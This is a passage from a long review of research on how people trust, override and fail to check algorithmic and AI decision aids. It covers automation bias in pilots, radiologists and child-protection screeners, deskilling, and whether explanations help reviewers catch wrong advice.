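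Another part of the explanation is whether people compare the algorithm with their own judgement or someone else's. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 new participants, none of whom saw any forecasts before choosing. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but participants were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. The 66% figure is closer to the situation of a recruiter who overrides a tool, because she is comparing it with her own judgement.

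The type of task seems to matter less than one might expect, since people favoured advice labelled as coming from an algorithm even about romantic attraction. Some earlier studies found a preference for human advice. People preferred their friends' recommendations of books and films to a recommender system's, and participants who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice about an operation more often than a computer's. Such preferences may be reasonable, because a friend may well know a person's taste better than the software does, and it is unclear how much weight a single doctor's advice deserves.

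There is some evidence that expertise reduces reliance. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 online participants and 70 professionals who worked in US national security. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, which suggests that they were not averse to algorithms in particular. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals forecast less accurately than the online participants. But that comparison rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that then happened. The finding that the professionals discounted both kinds of advice is therefore more secure than the claim that this made them less accurate.

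People can prefer algorithmic advice and still use it too little. In an experiment with 671 participants, some learned that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that it came from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should on average have moved halfway towards the single person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's.

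These explanations do not fully account for the results. On the airline task, people who had seen no errors had no clear preference in 2015, whereas two-thirds of the 2019 participants chose the algorithm. The samples may have differed, or attitudes may have changed. Still, the two explanations with the most direct experimental support are whether people have seen errors and how highly they rate themselves. Both concern a particular person's history with a particular system, so a label such as "averse" or "appreciative" is unlikely to describe a reviewer for long.

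### What a little control does

If people dislike being stuck with an algorithm's mistakes, they might accept it more readily when they can change its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by letting some participants adjust a model's forecasts. Participants made 20 forecasts, either of students' scores on a mathematics test or of the airline ranks of US states. Before starting, they learned the model's average error and chose between their own forecasts and the model's. The table shows how many chose the model, depending on what they could change.

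| What people could change | Test scores, laboratory | Airline ranks, online | Test scores, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 77% | not tested |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | not applicable | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles or ranks | not tested | 75% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | not applicable | 68% |

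The size of the permitted change made no detectable difference to how many people chose to use the model. Almost as many chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, although the model for test scores was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles and a 2-percentile change could correct little of a typical error. People also did not use all the control they had. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by an average of 5, and those limited to 2 moved it by 1.3.

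Most of these participants became more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model. In the airline task, however, people who could freely change ten forecasts did no better overall than people who could change none, partly because they made large changes. In a fourth experiment, people used one version of the model first and then chose how to continue. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it.

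This result is encouraging for designers who want people to use an accurate model, but less so for anyone who counts on a reviewer to catch mistakes. A recruiter who can slightly raise or lower a score may accept the tool more readily and forgive its errors more easily, even though being able to change scores doesn't help her see which ones are wrong.

### After an error

In the 2015 experiments, watching the model make ten or fifteen forecasts was enough to lower people's confidence in it. In the admissions task, average confidence was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. In the larger of the two airline experiments, the figures were 3.75 and 3.34. These figures reflect a whole batch of forecasts, so they do not show how much a single mistake lowers trust.

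People's stated trust can also change more than their behavior. Fike and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Klingbeil and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into an AI system's advice. Participants' trust ratings fell, but their reliance fell less, and they still followed the system too much. This need not contradict algorithm aversion, because people in the admissions experiment had to accept or reject the model for ten cases at once. A reviewer usually continues to see the aid's advice after it makes a mistake, and can keep following it case by case while telling a researcher that she no longer trusts it.

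Some errors damage trust more than others. In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues reported experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. When the aid made mistakes on targets that people found easy, they trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult targets, where they needed its help. They did worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult targets.

Simple mistakes are a good reason to doubt a person's advice, but they may be a weaker reason to doubt a machine's, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa. A screening tool might misread a date that any recruiter could read and still be good at scoring written answers. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated the model as better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake would contradict one of the main things they expected of it.

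They also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This may help explain why people lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after an error. A colleague who misjudges an application may do better next time, but a fixed program will treat the same application the same way until somebody changes it. A recruiter who has seen a tool misread one foreign degree is right to expect it to misread the next one, but she would be wrong to doubt its skills-test marks for that reason.

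Summarising work by de Visser, Pak and Shaw, Fike and colleagues write that regaining trust in a system may take different measures, such as an apology or an explanation, from those that first built it. When people attribute a failure to a temporary outside cause, they are slow to stop relying on the system.

Explaining why a system makes errors can restore more trust than is warranted. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. Knowing a reason increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted.

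Suppose a supplier tells a recruiter that its tool sometimes gives low marks to CVs laid out in two columns. If she can see the layout, she knows which ratings to check and can adjust her trust for those CVs specifically. If the dashboard shows only a colour for each CV, the explanation makes the errors seem understandable but doesn't help her find them. A supplier that measured only whether customers' trust had recovered would count both cases as successes.

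### Why experience at work rarely corrects trust

In most of these experiments, people who were meant to learn about a model saw the true answer within seconds. Reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly. Logg and colleagues note that it can take years to learn whether some forecasts were accurate, and in hiring, employers never learn how a rejected candidate would have done in the job.

Suppose a recruiter uses a tool that marks 20 of 200 applicants green and the other 180 red. She hires the green applicants and rejects the red ones, and 16 of the 20 hires do well in the job. If 36 of the rejected applicants would also have done well, the tool was right about 160 of the 200 applicants, or 80%. If none of them would have, it was right about 196, or 98%. She can't tell which is true, because in both cases she sees 16 good hires and 4 bad ones.

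Experience also shows her only one kind of error, since in all four cases she sees, the tool rated someone too highly. If these errors make her more cautious, she will probably check the greens more carefully, but she has no reason to recheck the reds, where a mistake means that a good candidate doesn't get the job. Judges face a similar problem with risk scores. A defendant kept in custody because of a high score can't show that he would not have reoffended.

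Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms where errors go unseen, so a recruiter's trust in red ratings may stay close to where it started, based mostly on the tool's reputation and the supplier's accuracy figure. Many of the errors she does notice will probably be ones that are obvious to a person, such as a misread date, and these may lower her trust more than their number justifies. She may also trust the tool more simply because it agrees with her, as Raees and Papangelis warn.

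Her confidence in her own judgment has the same problem. If she overrides a green rating and rejects the applicant, she won't find out whether she was right. After years of such decisions, she may feel experienced without knowing how accurate she is. Missing outcomes can distort both her trust in the system and her confidence in herself, and her reliance on the system depends on how the two compare.

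Few studies have followed people for long enough to test this. In a review not meant to be exhaustive, Fike and colleagues searched for experiments and surveys on AI advice under risk or conflicting information and selected six. Only one deliberately exposed people to system errors and measured how their reliance changed, and none formally analysed whether trust matched performance over time. Fike and colleagues call for studies of repeated use.

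The logistics planners in the review by Samu and colleagues are a rare example of users with long experience, and their trust fell partly because of frequent updates. Updates also make it harder to learn from outcomes. If a supplier changes its model every few months and a new employee's performance takes a year to judge, a recruiter will only ever have evidence about a version of the tool that she no longer uses.

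## Automation bias: why reviewers miss a system's errors

Reviewers often can't learn from an aid's errors because they never find out about them. But they also miss errors they could have caught using the evidence in front of them. Researchers attribute many of these misses to automation bias, in which people follow the aid instead of looking for evidence themselves. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name.

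### What counts as automation bias

A wrong decision that matches wrong advice is evidence of automation bias but not proof, because people can reach the same decision in other ways.

Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working well. Some researchers speak of automation bias when a person follows incorrect advice, and of complacency when a person misses something because the aid gave no warning. Others see the two as overlapping results of the same limits on attention. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe this dispute and then use the terms interchangeably.

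Anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it, can also be mistaken for automation bias. If a caseworker moves towards an aid's score of 50%, but would have moved just as far towards a colleague's estimate of 50%, the automation did not cause the shift. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to give some people the same advice from a human, and few experiments on automation bias do.

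A reviewer may also have good reasons to defer. If the aid is more accurate than she is and nothing in the files shows which of its answers are wrong, she does best to accept them all. All her mistakes will then come from following wrong advice, and an auditor who looked only at those mistakes would think her severely biased. She is biased only if she could have found evidence against the advice and either did not look for it or gave it too little weight.

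### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a source of information that was never wrong, so they had no good reason to defer to a computer aid when it was wrong. In the experiment, 80 students each flew eight short flights in a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, while also watching a map and a set of gauges and pressing the right button whenever an event appeared there. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate.

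The aid gave no message on six of the 100 events, and a student who failed to respond to one of these made an error of omission. On another six, it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and a student who followed it made an error of commission. The table below shows each group's results, reconstructed from averages in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
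|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows from the totals. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to obey.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid helped them with about 11 ordinary events and led them into errors on about 6 of the others. An organisation that measured only total accuracy would be right to keep the aid, but would not notice that its staff had become much worse at catching events the aid missed.

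Excessive trust does not explain these errors well. The students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it had announced only about 81% of events when it had announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of some responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they were asked about this after the flights and may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

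Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

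Adding a second reviewer may not help much either. When Skitka repeated the student experiment with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs, the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the people working alone. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment did not test pairs with no other work, but two reviewers who share a caseload are usually busy too.

### Attention and rare failures

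Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention explained much of both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students had to keep the joystick moving all the time but had to deal with the gauges only occasionally. Because the aid nearly always announced gauge events, it made sense for them to look at the target.

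In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated engine display while they also steered and managed fuel. They caught fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low, since a steady aid gives people little reason to keep checking it. They did not have this problem when monitoring the display was their only task.

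Bainbridge had already described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they think the machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Citing earlier research on vigilance, she pointed out that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. A more reliable machine makes this worse, because even less happens on the display.

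Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications and a screening tool that is wrong about 2% of them. If a proper check takes five minutes, she has to spend almost 17 hours to find four mistakes, and the other 196 checks will find nothing. Her employer may have told candidates that a person considers every application, but even a diligent recruiter could start skimming, because day after day checking seems like a waste of time.

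Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found automation bias in people with a single task too, and linked it more closely to mental load than to multitasking. The harder it is to verify that an aid is right, the more likely people are to trust it too much. A student could check a gauge at a glance, but a recruiter checking a "fit" score has to read the application and form her own view of the candidate, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

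Making people look at the evidence does not guarantee that they will use it. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which some participants called up all the readings they needed to see that the system's advice was wrong, but followed it anyway. A log showing that a reviewer opened a file therefore can't show that she weighed its contents.

### Wrong advice in radiology

Medicine provides the best evidence on professionals, because researchers can often establish the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

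| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. According to the release, the very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average.

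These differences are large, but the experiment compared right advice with wrong advice and had no readings without advice. On their own, the radiologists might have scored below 80%, and they might still have misjudged some of the 12 images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is an AI product, and its figures do not carry over directly to practice. The radiologists' only experience with the tool was also limited to ten correct suggestions.

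If the rates in the table held across all 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists would have got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 70%. The inexperienced radiologists probably did worse than the aid they were meant to check, and the very experienced did barely better than it.

In another experiment from 2023, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing compared each clinician's readings with and without an aid. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked at 200 knee MRI scans and decided whether the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, had ruptured. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would have the aid first. After 14 days, the clinicians read the same scans again under the other condition. The aid was a real system, and about 91% of its answers were right.

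It helped a great deal. Average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, which was better than either the clinicians or the aid managed alone. Across 8,000 readings, errors fell from about 1,020 to 290. In 132 of those 290, a clinician had been right without the aid and wrong after seeing its wrong answer. The researchers attributed these 132 errors, or 45.5% of the total, to automation bias. (It is a coincidence that the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study also scored 45.5%.)

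The 132 errors were 1.7% of all readings, so AI did not mislead doctors nearly half the time. The aid corrected about six other errors for each of these, which is partly why they make up a large share of the errors that remained.

A more useful figure is that clinicians gave in about a quarter of the time when they had been right and the aid was wrong, which happened in about 7% of readings. They kept their correct answer in 76% of these cases, a measure that Schemmer and colleagues call relative self-reliance. When the clinicians had been wrong and the aid was right, they accepted its correction 97% of the time, which is their relative AI reliance.

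Even a quarter may be too high, since people do not always give the same answer twice. In 0.8% of readings, a clinician was wrong without the aid but right with it, even though its advice was wrong. Following the advice can't explain those changes. Some of the 132 errors probably came from the same inconsistency on difficult scans, with clinicians changing from a right answer to a wrong one. Comparing each clinician's answers with and without the aid is still much better than assuming that the advice caused every error that matches it.

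The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the aid had misled them. One said that its mistakes were obvious. The clinicians had already seen examples of its wrong diagnoses in a briefing, which also warned them not to rely on it completely. The hospital's researchers proposed withholding the aid's answer on scans where it was most likely to mislead. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues have since studied this remedy in healthcare more generally, in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026).

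### How far expertise protects

Expertise helped in both experiments. In the knee study, the aid misled sports medicine specialists an average of 1.6 times each, trainees 3.1 times and clinicians from outside the specialty 4.5 times. But the specialists also made fewer errors of other kinds. Misled readings made up 42% of the specialists' errors with the aid, 41% of the trainees' and 51% of the other clinicians', so expertise reduced automation bias by roughly the same proportion as other errors.

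Reading times suggest one reason. With the aid, clinicians from outside the specialty cut their average time per scan from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds, while specialists took about as long as before (8.8 seconds without the aid and 8.4 with it). The specialists seem to have kept reading the scans themselves, whereas the others may have relied on the aid for some of the reading. The aid helped the non-specialists more, raising their accuracy from 79.0% to 95.5%, compared with 96.5% to 98.2% for specialists, but their lower accuracy without it also made them less able to check its output.

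In one small study, an AI's errors appeared to sway less experienced readers but not the most experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings in each group, the study can't establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the larger mammogram study suggests that they aren't.

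A reviewer can judge a case correctly and still follow a system's wrong advice when deciding what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists rated breast images and then chose how to manage each patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainees had categorized the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Similarly, a recruiter could think a candidate's answers were good but reject him because the dashboard showed red. She could then cite the AI's estimate instead of having to defend the decision alone.

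The reviews also stop short of treating expertise as a safeguard. Romeo and Conti find that expertise matters, as do people's knowledge of AI and the effort that checking takes. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency.

Medical experts learn from cases whose outcomes become known. A surgeon who operates on a knee, for example, sees whether the ligament was torn. A recruiter with 15 years' experience hasn't found out how the people she rejected would have performed, so there is less reason to expect her experience to protect her from automation bias.

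### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge also warned that operators who hand a task to a machine lose the skill they will need when it fails. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. The centres had begun to use an AI system that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors used the system for some examinations and not for others.

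The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were highly experienced. If they did lose skill, they lost it within three months of the system's arrival.

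However, this was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, so other changes over the same months could have affected the results. Counting the 734 examinations with AI, the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload might explain this lower rate with AI more easily than loss of skill.

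Three months of data from one procedure are also not enough to tell whether the doctors had become less able to spot adenomas or had merely got used to waiting for a highlight. If it was habit, they might recover after a few weeks without the system. A lasting loss of skill would be more serious for human review, because the organisation would be relying on a skill that its own tool was weakening. The question is even harder to answer for caseworkers and recruiters, who have no equivalent of an adenoma detection rate that would reveal a decline.

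### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also check some people's cases closely and others barely at all. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. Officials follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person's group and question it when it doesn't. If a tool wrongly rates a minority applicant as high-risk, an official who half expected that rating will see no reason to check it.

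In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers' jobs. Some had a prediction from an algorithm, and others had the same prediction from a human expert. Both groups also had other information that gave them reason to doubt the prediction. Comparing the two groups is necessary to distinguish automation bias from a general readiness to take advice. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

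The second experiment, with 904 participants, found the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. In line with the theory, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, but they did so whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, with the help of a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The effect in the second experiment may also have been a chance finding, or civil servants may differ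 from the public.

Selective adherence is a reasonable worry, but only one positive result supports it. The absence of automation bias in all three experiments is a firmer finding. It means only that people were no more likely to follow bad advice when a computer had produced it, and they may still have followed such advice too readily. Logg and colleagues did find that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice, but nothing in their experiments warned participants that the advice might be wrong.

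### When call screeners resisted wrong scores

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 the screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses the county's records on a family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

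For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the information that went into the tool's scores, so some families appeared to be at higher or lower risk than the model would have estimated from correct data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores. For each call, they could then compare the score on the screen, the correct score and what the screener did.

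The researchers first checked whether the screeners were using the tool, since people who ignore a system will also ignore its mistakes. After the county introduced it, screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

They could do this without suspecting a fault. Suppose the screen shows a score of 6 for a family whose correct score is 17. The screener has just heard a teacher describe bruises and has found two earlier investigations in the family's file. The low score doesn't fit this evidence, so she recommends an investigation. She may well think the tool has missed something, as she knows it sometimes does.

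Screeners had sources of information that many laboratory participants lack. They had the caller's account of what had happened, which was not part of the score. They could also search the county's records themselves, including records that the tool drew on, so errors in the tool's inputs did not affect what they saw. Participants in an online experiment usually have only the details on the page, which are often the same ones that the model used.

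But good information can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students had gauges that were never wrong and still obeyed the aid. The difference may be in how people get the evidence. For a student, checking the aid against the gauge was an extra step that took attention away from the joystick. A screener has to talk to the caller and look into the family's history anyway, so by the time she considers the score, she already has her own view that it can conflict with.

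Screeners also did this work every day, knew that a child could come to harm if they were wrong, and had the authority to disagree. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the county's workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They found that workers drew on knowledge of the case that the model did not have and on their own beliefs about what the model could and couldn't do. Workers also felt pressure from the organisation over how often they disagreed with the model. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these conditions contributed, because the county did not vary them one at a time.

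The Allegheny study has limits. It covers one county, and it measures screeners' decisions against the score the model should have given, which may have been a poor guide to what would happen to a child. Screeners still followed some of the wrong scores. Most importantly, the fault made the tool's scores conflict with the records, so a person who read the records could notice it. If a model rates poor families as riskier because the county has more records on people who use public services, its scores will match the file, and a screener who compares them will find nothing wrong.

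## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

Allegheny's screeners could reject wrong scores because they had their own evidence to compare them with. Designers hope explanations will give other reviewers a similar check. An explanation shows the reasons for the advice, which the reviewer can compare with what she knows about the case. If the advice is bad, the reasons should look bad too, so she can reject it.

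An explanation helps a reviewer tell right advice from wrong only if she reads it and knows enough to judge it. The reasons it gives also have to look sound when the advice is right and unsound when it is wrong. But a tool that screens candidates can mark down a good one for a reason that sounds sensible, or give good advice for a reason that makes no sense.

### Four ways to explain a refused loan

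A hypothetical lending aid starts every applicant at 60 points and recommends a loan for scores of 50 or more. One applicant gains 10 points for her income, loses 7 for each of two missed payments and loses 8 because she has been in her job for only eight months. Her score is 60 + 10 − 14 − 8 = 48, so the aid recommends refusal. The loan officer could see any of four common kinds of explanation.

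| Kind | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Income +10, missed payments −14, time in job −8 |
| Examples | Four of the five most similar past borrowers failed to repay |
| Counterfactual | With one missed payment instead of two, the aid would have recommended approval |
| Written reasons | The applicant recently missed two payments and is new in her job, so she may struggle to repay |

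Researchers have tested feature weights more than any other kind of explanation. For text, the weights usually appear as highlighted words. In a points system like this one, the weights are the calculation itself. For more complex models, methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate the weights, and the estimate can misrepresent what the model did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the system reached its output.

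An officer who knew that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake could use most of these explanations to correct the score to 55 and approve the loan. But if the facts are right, she can't tell from any of them whether this applicant will repay.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

In early experiments, people given advice with explanations did better than people working alone, which seemed to show that explanations worked. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the aids in these experiments were much more accurate than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, people with the aid 75%, and the aid alone 87%. Explanations could therefore have raised people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the aid more often.

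*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did considerably better than people alone, but slightly worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Bansal's team therefore used aids about as accurate as their participants. People judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. The aid was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants saw the aid's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each condition had around 100 people. For reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so copying the aid was not enough to earn it.

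On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy. Those who saw the aid's recommendation and confidence averaged 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words averaged 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

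Better explanations did not solve the problem. Some participants saw highlighted phrases that a researcher had chosen by hand, but this brought no significant improvement. For the law questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for every possible answer, so when the aid chose a wrong answer, participants read a reasonable-sounding case for it.

The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the aid was unsure. People then agreed with the aid less in those cases, but when they doubted it they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

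Book reviews were an exception. When the aid was wrong, people who saw highlights supporting its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly without help, and they learned after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the aid's obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less.

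### When people can see the whole model

Part of the problem might be that many explanations only approximate the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The simplest version used only bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. Some participants could see the formula, while others got the same predictions without seeing it.

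The formula greatly overvalued apartments with too many bathrooms. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. Participants who saw the formula could have worked this out, yet in the first experiment they corrected the prediction less than those who did not see it. A second experiment with lower prices found the same result.

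People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where accepting its predictions would have made them more accurate.

The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula no longer did worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, they did worse again, but the difference almost disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. This supports the researchers' suspicion, but a person or software must recognise that a case is unusual before such a message can be shown.

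The researchers themselves could see from the formula that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they designed test apartments to exploit this. They had time to study the model as a whole, but participants had to price one apartment after another.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Explanations sometimes help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, they moved towards the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation.

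These mixed results may arise partly because some explanations save more effort than others. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an aid against the effort of doing the task alone and the ease of accepting the aid's answer. If a recruiter needs five minutes to read an application and four to check an explanation against it, the explanation saves her little time, and she may well accept the rating without checking.

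The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated aid suggested one. The aid was generally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the aid was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, where the exit was hard to find without help, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right") did not help, since people had to trace every step on the maze themselves. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

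People also checked more when a right answer earned them more. Over-reliance fell when the researchers raised the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze. If an aid is wrong a fifth of the time, correcting every mistake earns a person an extra 0.2 cents per maze on average at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

These results may not carry over to office work, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in its explanation. A lending aid can be wrong about an applicant even when every figure in its explanation is correct.

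### A maze, a citation and a prediction of reoffending

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can help a person and an aid do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the aid's answer.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanations allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the aid together did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the aid's recommendations and confidence without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were public. A stronger test would be to have someone classify the explanations before the experiments.

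A maze shows how an explanation can help people check advice. Finding a way out may mean trying many dead ends, while checking a drawn route only means following it. An unbroken route proves that the exit can be reached, but if the route goes through a wall, the person learns only that this route fails and still has to solve the maze.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question people have to answer. Fok and Weld predict that if people had to say which of three exits was nearest, a route to one exit would not help much, and they would need to see the shortest route to each. Ranking job candidates is a similar problem, because a good reason to interview one candidate doesn't show that she is better than the others.

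A legal citation is partly checkable. Suppose a language model advises a caseworker that a court ruling prevents her from refusing a housing application, and cites a paragraph of the judgment. She can quickly find out whether the ruling exists and whether the paragraph supports the advice. She needs more legal knowledge to tell whether the ruling applies to this applicant or whether a later one has overturned it. If she finds that the citation is false, she still doesn't know what the law requires.

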